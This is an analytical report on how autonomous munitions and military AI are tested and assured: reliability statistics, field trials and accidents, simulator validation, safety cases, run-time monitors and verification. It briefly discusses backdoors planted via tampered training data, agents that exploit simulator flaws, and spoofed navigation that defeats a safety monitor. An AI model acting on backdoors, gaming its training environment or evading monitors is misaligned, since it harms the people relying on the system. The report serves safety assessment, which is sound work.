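An assessor might want 95 per cent confidence that a munition fails less than once in 1,000 uses, when it was designed to fail no more than once in 10,000. Without a prior belief about whether the munition meets its design goal, the assessor needs 2,995 failure-free trials. A prior belief of 90 per cent that it does reduces this to 830, but a belief of 50 per cent increases it to about 3,270, and 10 per cent to about 5,710. In Zhao and colleagues' own example, which has a stricter goal, the requirement falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million with strong prior belief and rises to 476 million with weak belief.

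An assessor who is already 95 per cent sure that a weapon meets its goal needs no trials, so the grounds for that belief need as much scrutiny as trials do. A good record with similar weapons could be one such ground. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no earlier opinion, who has seen a method succeed *n* times out of *n*, should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding next time. Reaching 90 per cent would therefore take eight earlier weapons, built in the same way, that all met the goal. Showing by trials alone that even one of them met a goal of 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 trials. A prior belief of 90 per cent in a new machine-learning weapon therefore seems hard to justify from the record of earlier weapons, though there might be other grounds for it if the design is simple and well understood.

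With this method, if the assessor's only prior belief concerns a goal of 1 in 10,000, no number of failure-free trials will support a claim better than that.

A failure during testing also increases the amount of testing needed. In an example with one death during the test drives, the classical calculation required 243 million miles and the conservative Bayesian one 3.88 billion. The Bayesian figure is higher because a good car might be so safe that even one death would be extremely unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

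Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the type of failure matters too. They studied a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If, for all the assessor knows, a good monitor might practically never make one of these mistakes, a single failure of known type reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. Confidence does recover if the assessor can establish a realistic minimum rate for each mistake, but in one case recovery took about a thousand times more evidence than an analysis that lumped the mistakes together would have suggested.

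The zero comes from a very sceptical prior and is not a reason to scrap a munition after one error. But the finding about records applies directly to weapons. If a trial report gives only a percentage of successes, an assessor who relies on it cannot tell whether the failures were false alarms or misses, and may be far too optimistic.

Proof can also reduce the number of trials needed. If engineers prove that the software behaves correctly in 90 per cent of the situations it will meet, weighted by how often they occur, they need to test only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* gives the total failure probability as the share left unproved multiplied by the failure rate within that share. To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers then need to show a rate of 1 in 1,000 in the unproved tenth. That would take 2,995 trials without a failure, instead of 29,956 across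 all situations.

### What war does to the assumptions

All these numbers apply to the mix of situations in the trials. Engineers call the mix that a system meets in use its operational profile, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that the tests must represent it statistically. Suppose that, in trials, a munition makes 1 wrong attack in 1,000 approaches over open country and 5 in 100 approaches near a town. The overall rate is 0.55 per cent, but if half the wartime approaches are near towns, the expected rate is 2.55 per cent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes this kind of re-weighting. It is useful if the planners know the wartime mix, but it can't supply a result for a situation that was missing from the trials. The 5 per cent is also uncertain, since 5 failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent.

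Evidence from one setting can support a reliability claim in another, but often only weakly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, modelled a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer. Given 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. An army that tests in a desert and fights in a city would usually be wrong to believe that the city is no worse.

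Trials are also less independent than the formula assumes. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share setups and operators. If a team makes 300 runs in 30 sorties of ten, and the weather and layout on each sortie decide all ten results, it has only 30 independent trials. The lowest failure rate it can rule out at 95 per cent confidence then rises from about 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, assuming that test results were independent gave the most optimistic answer. When they allowed for doubt about that assumption, confidence first rose with the number of failure-free tests and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures could mean only that conditions had stayed easy. A weapon that has operated for years without meeting an enemy may have a clean record for the same reason.

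Software updates cause a different problem, since the old trials tested the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited harm to reliability. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, the old results count in part, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. For the munition whose 830 clean trials supported the 1-in-1,000 claim, an assessor who is 99 per cent sure of this needs about 240 more trials. One who is 80 per cent sure needs about 2,190, more than the old version needed. The number is higher because the assessor was 90 per cent sure that the old version met its design goal, but is only 80 per cent sure that the new one is no worse.

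How much earlier tests count towards an updated version should depend on what changed. If programmers add one radar to a library, they may be able to show that the other entries still work as before. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input, so it is much harder to be 99 per cent sure that it still works as before. If no earlier tests counted, a team that changes its software every four weeks would need about 107 clean trials a day to support a 1-in-1,000 claim for each version. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a US defence study that called conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts".

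An enemy probably weakens test evidence more than anything else does. Random trials measure how often a munition fails in situations that arise by chance, but an enemy can create situations that make it fail. Suppose the munition dives on a harmless transmitter whenever two particular signals overlap, which happens by chance in 1 approach out of 10,000. It would have about a 74 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without meeting this overlap. An enemy who captures a munition and experiments with it may find the combination and broadcast it during every attack. The munition would then fail on nearly every approach instead of 1 in 10,000, although the munition itself has not changed.

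More random trials only partly help. Thirty thousand would probably expose this overlap, but the enemy needs just one weakness that the testers missed. The enemy can also undermine prior evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify their belief about summer driving with weather and traffic statistics, and the weather does not react to the car. But when engineers prove that a munition works in 90 per cent of situations, that figure depends on the mix of situations, which the enemy can change.

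Statistics are still useful in war because enemies have limited time and money for decoys and can't affect whether a battery works after two years in storage. Testers can also use their own team to look for cases where the weapon fails. Any failures the team finds are valuable, but if it finds none, its attempts can't be counted in the formula as random trials, because the result depends on how good the team was compared with the enemy.

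### Weapons that need only modest reliability

A munition may not need to be as reliable as an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because their users accept complicated technology in exchange for protection from the enemy. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood considers it possible to justify claims of relatively modest reliability scientifically, and that level may be enough for many weapons.

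The reply is largely right about hitting targets. If a miss only wastes the munition, 95 per cent reliability may be enough, and 59 trials without a failure would support that claim at 95 per cent confidence. An army could repeat a test of that size for each important change in software or enemy jamming.

Showing that a new weapon is better than the old one can take more tests, even if neither is very reliable. *Physical AI* warns that success rates of 60 and 70 per cent over 20 trials may differ only by chance. Testers would need roughly 350 trials of each weapon to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

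The reply is weaker for sparing civilians, because a munition has many chances to make a mistake in one flight. With 200 harmless transmitters in the search area and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm during a full search is about 18 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000. To support that rate, testers would need about 59,900 encounters with harmless transmitters, or 299 flights with 200 encounters each. This is a lot of flying but perhaps not impossible, and replayed recordings could provide some of the evidence.

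The reply fails for rare disasters. Suppose an army plans to launch 10,000 munitions and will accept a 10 per cent chance that at least one hits an airliner. Each munition can then have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting one. Supporting that figure by trials alone would take about 300,000 flights without such an error, thirty times the number the army plans to launch. Keeping the munitions away from air routes would be far cheaper.

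## What trials and simulations have shown

The calculations above give every trial equal weight, but simulator runs, flights over an empty range and exercises against troops trying to fool the weapon expose different faults. Developers usually start with the cheapest trials and work towards those most like war. Their published results provide a good deal of evidence on whether machines can fly and steer themselves, but much less on whether they pick the right target.

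### From the simulator to a live opponent

The radar-hunting munition described earlier illustrates what each stage can catch. In a pure simulation, engineers run the munition's software on a computer that supplies artificial radar signals. They can try millions of combinations cheaply, which makes this the best stage for finding rare mistakes in the program's logic. But the simulation won't show a component drifting when hot unless somebody thought to model the drift. It can also miss errors in the munition's signal library if the engineers use the same library to label the artificial signals. If a wrongly drawn frequency band in that library includes a civil radar, the engineers' labels and the munition will both identify the radar as an enemy, and the munition will pass the test.

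Next, in hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers put the real seeker and computer on a bench and feed them simulated signals. If they also heat the bench, they should find the drifting component. They then fly the whole munition in range trials, where launch shock, vibration and real background signals can disrupt it. Range staff know where every transmitter is and keep bystanders away, which is necessary for safety but removes most surprises.

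Operational tests involve ordinary users and, ideally, an opponent who is free to react. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the US Air Force requested, explains that the service traditionally ran developmental tests before operational ones. A system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed was ready for fielding.

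The committee concluded that this sequence does not work for AI. Engineers retrain a model whenever conditions change, so development never really ends, and a pass in an operational test applies to a version that may soon be replaced. The committee wanted testing to continue in service, with instruments on the weapon recording its sensor data when it malfunctioned. Some self-driving cars already do something similar, saving data when the software's choice differs from the human driver's. This approach suits a patrol boat that returns to base. A munition has no human driver for comparison and usually destroys its recorder on impact, so its developers would have to transmit the data during flight, despite any enemy jamming.

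The old sequence of testing before fielding sometimes breaks down for other reasons. AARGM-ER is a new American missile that homes in on radars. FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon's test office does not expect initial operational tests until after the missile reaches initial operational capability, when ordinary units can use it. In fiscal 2025 only one of three tests against simulated air defences succeeded, and in one of the others range safety staff terminated the missile after release. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent, so the results don't establish that the missile is bad, but units may receive it before anyone has a better estimate.

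### The X-62A flights

The most advanced public trials of machine-learning software in a fighter used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran them under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, using programs called "agents" that were trained to fly and fight. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme went from dogfights between simulated F-16s to a real aircraft in less than three years, and the agents first flew the X-62A over several days in December 2022.

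The team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that in September 2023 the X-62A also flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over from the agents. The aircraft also has a safety trip system, which disconnects the software if it exceeds set limits. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which tests its own agents on the aircraft, said that because of this system a team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

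On a later flight, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat while the agents flew the aircraft and responded in real time to a simulated threat. The U.S. Air Force described the flight as a series of test points, each a part of a dogfight, used to validate the models and test their performance.

The U.S. Air Force presents the dogfights as proof that people can safely use non-deterministic AI, whose behaviour can vary between runs, in aviation. This is fair as a claim about what is possible, since a single well-run flight could establish it, but it does not show how often the software fails. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a fault, the result would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight, and the team was rewriting the software throughout. The team may well have much more data than 21 results, because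 a flight can include several engagements. But lines of code and hours between updates measure how fast the team worked, not how often an agent did something dangerous.

The dogfights also did not test target selection, the decision that makes a weapon autonomous. Each began with a known opponent, so the agents had to control the flight path but did not have to find that opponent among airliners and friendly fighters. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, new live sensors on the aircraft will let researchers test how software combines data from several sensors. That is closer to the problem of recognising a target.

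### Drone boats and falling drones

In May 2025 the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats when many rejected their inputs and automatically went to idle. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number idled at over a dozen. Sailors were towing them to shore until nine the next morning. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American arms company Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, while four sailors warned in a follow-up report that lives could be at risk unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately.

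A fail-safe boat should go idle on empty water, but a dozen boats drifting among other vessels at night became a hazard. Anduril attributes such an episode to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. If that is right, this was a common-mode failure, and the dozen stopped boats count as evidence of one fault, not twelve.

A month later, on 23 June, a drone boat under tow in a Californian marina started its engine, ran past its support boat and capsized the support boat. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received an "inadvertent command". A spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. In July, during another naval test, one drone boat stalled and a second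 rammed it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water.

Reuters, which obtained videos of the July collision, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This is one anonymous account, and the Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. But the account is plausible, because companies can each test their own products thoroughly without testing them together. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris says it stands behind the product's safety, and the pause alone does not show that its software caused either accident.

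Anduril's flying drones have also crashed in tests and exercises. In November 2025 an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released an Altius, a winged drone that can carry munitions, to see whether it would take flight. The Altius nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and soon afterwards a second one spiralled to earth in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* takes its account of both crashes from an Air Force test summary. It also describes a Ghost X, a small helicopter drone, that spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany in January 2025.

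Anduril replied that these were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that failure is an intentional part of development. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company said in a blog post that it runs thousands of tests a year. It also said that it found and fixed the cause of the Ghost X crash, and that soldiers flew the drone successfully later in the same exercise. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* defends the company on similar grounds.

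The general point is right, because a developer whose tests never fail is probably testing too gently, and a crash on a range does far less harm than the same crash in a war. The reply is less convincing for Altius, because Anduril had already described that drone as battle-ready and says it has sent hundreds to Ukraine. Customers need to know how often a drone already on sale still fails. Anduril told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results, and Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed. Flight hours are also the wrong measure for failures that happen as soon as an aircraft releases the drone. Two such failures would be alarming in 10 air launches but might be acceptable in 200, and the 2,000 hours don't show how many air launches there were.

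Anduril says one Army brigade flew its Ghost X drone for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties, and performed 300 per cent more effectively against its opponents than units without the drone. The number of sorties is helpful, but the 300 per cent figure is hard to use without knowing what "effectively" meant or whether the units were otherwise alike. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance in cold, in heat and at altitude, but said it needed better power management in extreme cold.

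These accidents involved bad commands, a faulty rotor and incompatible software, but no machine chose the wrong target. Such faults affect whether a weapon is available and reliable. A company could fix them all and still have a weapon with a dangerous false-alarm rate.

### Targets that look unlike the training data

A recognition program learns to identify tanks from labelled examples. Testers usually measure it on examples held back from training, but these share the season, camera angles and paint of the examples it learned from. The National Academies committee considered it certain that AI models in service would encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. The committee also concluded from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to drone video, that users have to retrain models as conditions change.

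For natural changes, testers can at least list what might vary. Suppose a recognition program has to work in five kinds of weather, on four kinds of terrain, against three states of camouflage and from six viewing angles. That makes 360 combinations. Showing 95 per cent reliability in each, at 59 trials without a failure, would take 21,240 trials. No range could stage them all at reasonable cost, so most would have to use recorded or artificial images, with live trials kept for the combinations in which engineers trust the program least. Measuring a single average over all 360 would cost much less, but the average could hide the fact that the program fails whenever snow covers a vehicle under camouflage netting.

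Camouflage mostly makes a program overlook a target, while a decoy makes it attack the wrong thing, so testers need to count the two errors separately when they measure robustness.

Deliberate deception is harder to sample because the opponent picks the conditions. Somebody who tampers with the training data can plant a "backdoor", which makes the program behave normally until a chosen pattern appears and then misidentify whatever carries it. The committee warned that the best available tests may not detect some backdoors before the pattern appears. This is plausible because testers who don't know the pattern have almost no chance of including it in a random sample.

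The committee considered published experiments on such attacks a poor guide to combat because most measured performance on standard image collections, which do not adequately represent operational attacks. Making a program more resistant to deception often reduced its ordinary performance, and nobody understood this trade-off even on those collections. Defences trained against known attacks did not work against new ones. A claim that a recognition program is "robust" should therefore list the attacks it withstood, and withstanding those does not show that it will withstand new ones.

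The committee noted that much of the research assumed the attacker had unimpeded access to the model, which is unlikely if the Air Force protects its systems in the usual ways. That seems reasonable for software on a guarded server or in an aircraft that returns to base, but less so for an expendable munition, which an enemy may capture intact. Encryption may prevent the enemy from reading the software, but they could still show a working seeker one object after another and record which ones it accepts as targets.

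The evidence on jamming, a cruder way to change the conditions, is clearer. Anduril acknowledges that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled against electronic warfare early in the war in Ukraine. It says the redesigned Ghost X later met new performance standards in US government electronic-warfare tests, the kind of test the original Ghost needed before it went to Ukraine.

### How engineers check a simulator

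Live trials can cover so few combinations of conditions that the rest of the evidence depends on the simulator's accuracy. To validate a simulator, engineers record its predictions for chosen conditions, fly the real weapon in those conditions and compare the results. They should record the predictions before the flights, because anybody can adjust a simulator to reproduce flights already made. They can also compare intermediate quantities, such as the strength of the signal at the seeker, because two errors may cancel in the final result and a comparison of hits and misses would not reveal them.

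The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) holds that testers must combine digital models with live data to keep the models consistent with real operations. An official on the Air Force Research Laboratory's project gave the same reason for flying the X-62A. The team had trained agents in simulation and needed to measure how live flight differed.

Agreement on average is not enough. Suppose a munition makes 90 per cent of its approaches by day and 10 per cent at dusk, and the simulator predicts that 2 per cent of approaches will end in a wrong attack at either time. In reality the rate is 1 per cent by day and 11 per cent at dusk. The live average is

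0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

which matches the simulator exactly. A commander who relies on it and attacks only at dusk will make more than five times as many mistakes as expected.

To find the discrepancy, testers have to compare the simulator with live flights separately for day and dusk. Forty live approaches at dusk would be enough for a rough check. If the simulator were right, three or more wrong attacks would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, whereas at the true rate they would occur about 83 per cent of the time. A programme that flew day and dusk in their natural proportions would need about 400 flights to collect those 40. Testers can therefore save flights by flying difficult conditions more often than they occur and correcting the overall average afterwards. They cannot make a separate comparison for a condition that nobody has thought of, such as a particular mix of wet road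 and low sun, and the simulator may be badly wrong there without affecting the average.

Learned software makes this worse because an agent trained in a simulator keeps the actions that score well, including any that work only because the simulator is inaccurate. It may therefore steer towards situations in which the simulator is wrong. Live tests should include the manoeuvres that the agent uses most, and testers should update this selection after each retraining.

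Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that in American defence one organisation builds an AI system and another tests it, and that many methods from AI research are inadequate for this arrangement. Independent testing is valuable, but a tester without the training data can't easily work out which conditions the developer left out of it.

### Ranges, staff and guidance since 2023

In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and was improvising for each project. Nobody below the service's top leaders had the authority to change this across the department. The Pentagon's test office had not yet published formal guidance on AI.

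Officials have made the most visible progress on the missing guidance. During fiscal 2024 DOT&E finished resolving comments on a set of manuals, including one on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems and one on validating simulations. By January 2025, as Bertuca (2025) reports in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, the office was citing several newly released manuals as a help to testers. The same annual report said that testers still lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI and electronic warfare. Testing a weapon against jamming, for example, requires a jammer, a place to use it and someone who can interpret the result, even when a manual describes the test.

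Staff are in short supply partly because of the cuts to the test office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the office's staff now handle programmes in kinds of warfare they don't know. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, had said its proposed reforms depended partly on a trained test workforce and modern infrastructure.

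Test ranges are also too small for some weapons. AARGM-ER flies so far that most test facilities can't contain a meaningful trial, so testers have to coordinate several. DOT&E lists testing long-range, networked attacks among the gaps in the country's open-air ranges. A munition that searches a wide area for hours is similarly hard to test, and confining the trial to a small part of that area also means the munition encounters fewer harmless objects.

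GAO's *Navy Vessel Testing* found in January 2026 that the Navy had not developed or sustained the physical and digital assets it needs to improve operational tests. According to GAO, the Navy agreed to a recommendation that it produce a coherent plan for digital test infrastructure, and partly agreed to one that it decide the future of the ship on which it tests self-defence weapons. It rejected a third, that fleet commands take part consistently in planning the tests. This is unfortunate, because the fleet knows best how crews will really use a weapon, and planners who lack that knowledge may choose the wrong conditions for both simulations and live trials.

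## Safety arguments, formal proof and automatic cut-offs

No test programme can cover every condition a weapon may meet, so engineers have to argue from the conditions they tested to the ones they didn't. An assurance case is a written record of that argument and its evidence, which other people can check. Engineers can strengthen the case by proving mathematically how part of the software behaves, or by adding a simple monitor that overrides the software when the weapon nears a set limit.

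### Claims, evidence and doubts

When the argument concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases spread in Britain after a 1974 law replaced piecemeal rules for each industry with general goals. They became part of offshore regulation in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

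In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each write a safety argument. The manual explains that this works because airliners operate in a stable, well-understood setting. Military aircraft do not, so a single safety argument has to cover the equipment, the people and the place of use. The need for a single argument is even stronger for a munition that flies without supervision.

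An assurance case starts from a top claim, such as "The train is safe", the example in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Engineers break the claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and explain why the sub-claims together justify the top claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or a step in the argument.

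Assurance 2.0, a framework proposed by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires engineers to deal with every defeater, or reason to doubt the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to a claim that monitoring will detect all novel cyberattacks within a day. Engineers can refute a doubt about the evidence, change the system to reduce it, or record it as a residual doubt for the approving officials to accept. If nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt, the case fails. Practitioners decide which doubts are significant, much as officials decide what confidence is "sufficient" under the American directive.

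### A munition that may attack only naval radars

Suppose an army wants to use a loitering munition against the radars of enemy warships in a stated sea area. The top claim of the safety argument is that the munition has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking anything else during a flight of up to two hours. These figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an attack outside the area is at most 1 in 10,000 | Navigation trials, with and without jamming | The enemy may send false satellite signals |
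| The munition wrongly marks at most 1 in 10,000 transmitters of other types | Replayed recordings and live flights | The recordings may omit some civil radars |
| The area holds at most two such transmitters, and no neutral ship carries the same radar as the enemy | Surveillance before launch and shipping records | A neutral frigate may arrive after launch (weakest link) |
| The chance that a failed cut-off leads to a wrong attack is at most 1 in 10,000 | Bench tests and deliberate faults in flight | One fault may disable both the navigation and the cut-off |

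The risks from navigation, recognition and the cut-off add up to at most 4 in 10,000, allowing for the two harmless transmitters the munition may meet. The limit is 10 in 10,000, which leaves 6 in 10,000 for the neutral frigate. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a frigate arrives during the flight, and the munition recognises its radar 99 per cent of the time, the frigate alone adds 99 in 10,000, bringing the total to about ten times the limit.

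Better recognition software would not help, because the munition would already be recognising the radar correctly, but on the wrong ship. Shortening the flight would help, but if neutral ships arrive at a steady rate, the army would have to cut it from two hours to about seven minutes to stay within the limit. The army would probably do better to keep a patrol aircraft over the area and give its crew a way to call off the attack.

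Engineers can settle every claim except the weakest before the munition leaves the factory. The weakest requires someone to gather new evidence about ship traffic before every launch.

Some engineers measure confidence by counting the doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this measure, which records three resolved doubts out of four as 3|4. In the naval example, 3|4 would look respectable even though the remaining doubt is enough to defeat the top claim. A team could also raise the score to 19|20 by adding sixteen trivial doubts and resolving them all. A list of the unresolved doubts, with an estimate of the harm each could cause, would be much more useful to an approving official.

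### The two York methods

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building these cases. One, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers components that learn from data, such as the munition's recognition software. In six stages, engineers identify the safety requirements that depend on the component, translate them into measurable ones, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and install it in the complete system. Each stage adds part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that this produced 34 pieces of safety evidence.

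Engineers have to be most precise when they make the requirements measurable. "Identify pedestrians", for example, becomes a rule that the box the software draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension. For the munition, "attack only naval radars" might become a maximum false-alarm rate for each type of civil transmitter at each signal strength. Hawkins and colleagues also require people outside the development team to verify the model on data the developers have not seen, since developers might otherwise tune the model to that data.

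AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are already correct. A team could therefore complete all six stages and still produce a munition that attacks the neutral frigate, because "recognise this type of radar" was the wrong requirement. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that engineers must combine AMLAS with methods that deal with the wider system. The paper reports uses in sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts, and says AMLAS has supported guidance in defence. It also describes a prostate-cancer system whose clinical use revealed hazards that its designers had not identified. These reported uses are evidence that the method is workable, but the researchers are still evaluating how effective it is.

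The wider system is the subject of Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE has eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Define a safe way of operating.
4. Derive safety requirements.
5. Design the system to meet them.
6. Manage hazardous failures.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended context.
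8. Verify the system.

The engineers have to argue that the machine is safe within its operating context and stays safe if it leaves that context. They must also show that it can recognise the boundary in time. In one example, a drone that can fly in winds of 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, sets its wind limit at 12 km/h to allow for imperfect sensors. The naval munition could keep similar margins for position and flight time. But its operating context also requires that no neutral warships are present, and its seeker can't detect a ship's nationality. The munition could leave its operating context without moving if a neutral warship arrived.

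SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and does not cover the extra risks of several machines working together. It also stops at deployment, so engineers need other methods for the in-service monitoring that JSP 936, the British policy described earlier, expects. Most of the guidance would transfer to a munition, but engineers would need to list the hazards carefully, because destroying an enemy radar is the weapon's purpose while destroying the same type of radar on a neutral ship is a hazard.

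### A monitor that can overrule the software

Run-time assurance limits the harm that complex software can do when its developers can't fully verify it. In the design described in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), a primary controller, which may contain machine learning, proposes an action. A simpler filter that engineers trust more checks the action against safety limits, passing safe commands through unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. The X-62A's trip system, described earlier, works on a similar principle.

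*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A Simplex system switches from the primary controller to a backup. An active set invariance filter changes the primary controller's command only as much as needed to keep the system within its limits. A Simplex system is easier to explain for a munition. The monitor checks the munition's position, the backup is a fixed turn, and the switching rule must start the turn while there is still room to complete it.

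Suppose the munition flies straight at the edge of its area at speed *v*. In still air, a turn at bank angle *φ* needs a forward distance of *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the monitor and controls take *t* seconds to react and the position may be wrong by *e* metres, the backup must take over at a distance of at least

*d* = *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*) + *vt* + *e*

At 50 metres a second, with a 30-degree bank, a two-second delay and a possible error of 200 metres, *d* is about 740 metres. The rule works whatever the primary controller does, so engineers can check it without understanding the neural network, but it relies on the munition's measured position. If false satellite signals shift that position by 5 kilometres, the munition could be more than 4 kilometres outside the area before the monitor reacts.

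A monitor is most useful for quantities that simple equipment can measure, such as position, height and time since launch. Checking whether a radar belonged to an enemy warship would require another recognition program, which might be as hard to verify as the first. Run-time assurance is therefore much better at keeping a munition inside an area than at preventing it from attacking the wrong ship there.

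### The safe state of an armed munition

When the monitor takes over, the backup has to do something safe. A patrol boat can often stop, although the idle drone boats in the Navy exercise described earlier showed that stopping can also be hazardous. A munition in flight doesn't have that option, and it is carrying explosives and running out of fuel.

Aborting an attack is usually the right first step, provided the munition still has enough height to pull out of its dive, but it then has to fly somewhere else. Loitering gives a person time to assess the situation, if the munition's radio link and navigation are working. Without navigation, it may drift towards ships or the coast. Even with a link, the person may need longer than expected. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from its software. A munition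 flying at 50 metres a second covers 1,750 metres in that time.

Returning saves the munition, but it requires reliable navigation and a cleared landing site, and it brings live explosives towards friendly forces. Self-destruction ends the flight at once and may be acceptable over empty water, but not over a crowded harbour. A false trigger could also drop debris on people below. Disarming the warhead and ditching the munition avoids the explosion, but may leave a dangerous object in the sea or give the enemy an intact seeker to study.

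No single state is safe after every fault. For the naval munition, a reasonable rule would be to abort, disarm the warhead if the design allows it, loiter over a clear part of the area for a few minutes, and ditch there if nobody intervenes. If it has lost its navigation, it should skip the loitering and ditch while its last reliable position still puts it over clear water. The engineers have to settle these rules before launch and test each branch with the faults that would trigger it.

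A cautious monitor also makes the weapon easier to defeat. If jamming sends every munition into the sea, the enemy can protect its ships with a jammer. Avižienis and colleagues describe this conflict between safety and availability. The army may have to accept losing munitions this way in busy waters, but in an empty area it could let the munition continue for longer on a backup compass and clock.

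### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing shows how a neural network behaves on the inputs tested, while formal verification can cover every input in a defined set, even an infinite one. Engineers specify a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of permitted outputs. They then use a verification tool to try to prove that the network's output *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*, or to find an input for which it doesn't.

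Many tools do this by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Take a tiny network that receives a number *a* between 0 and 1, copies it twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. A crude tool that doesn't track that the copies are equal lets each vary separately between 0 and 1, so it calculates a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and analysing each half separately narrows the calculated range to −0.5 to 0.5. More splitting narrows it further but takes longer. Better tools track how the values are related and need fewer splits, but they can still run out of time on large networks.

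Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that seven verification tools competed on 25 groups of problems and that α,β-CROWN came first. The networks ranged from about a hundred adjustable parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, was in the extended track, which was for problems that fewer than half of the participants had voted to put in the main one. The extended track also included two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, which their designers had cut to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof that such a network gives a stable answer does not show that the answer is right.

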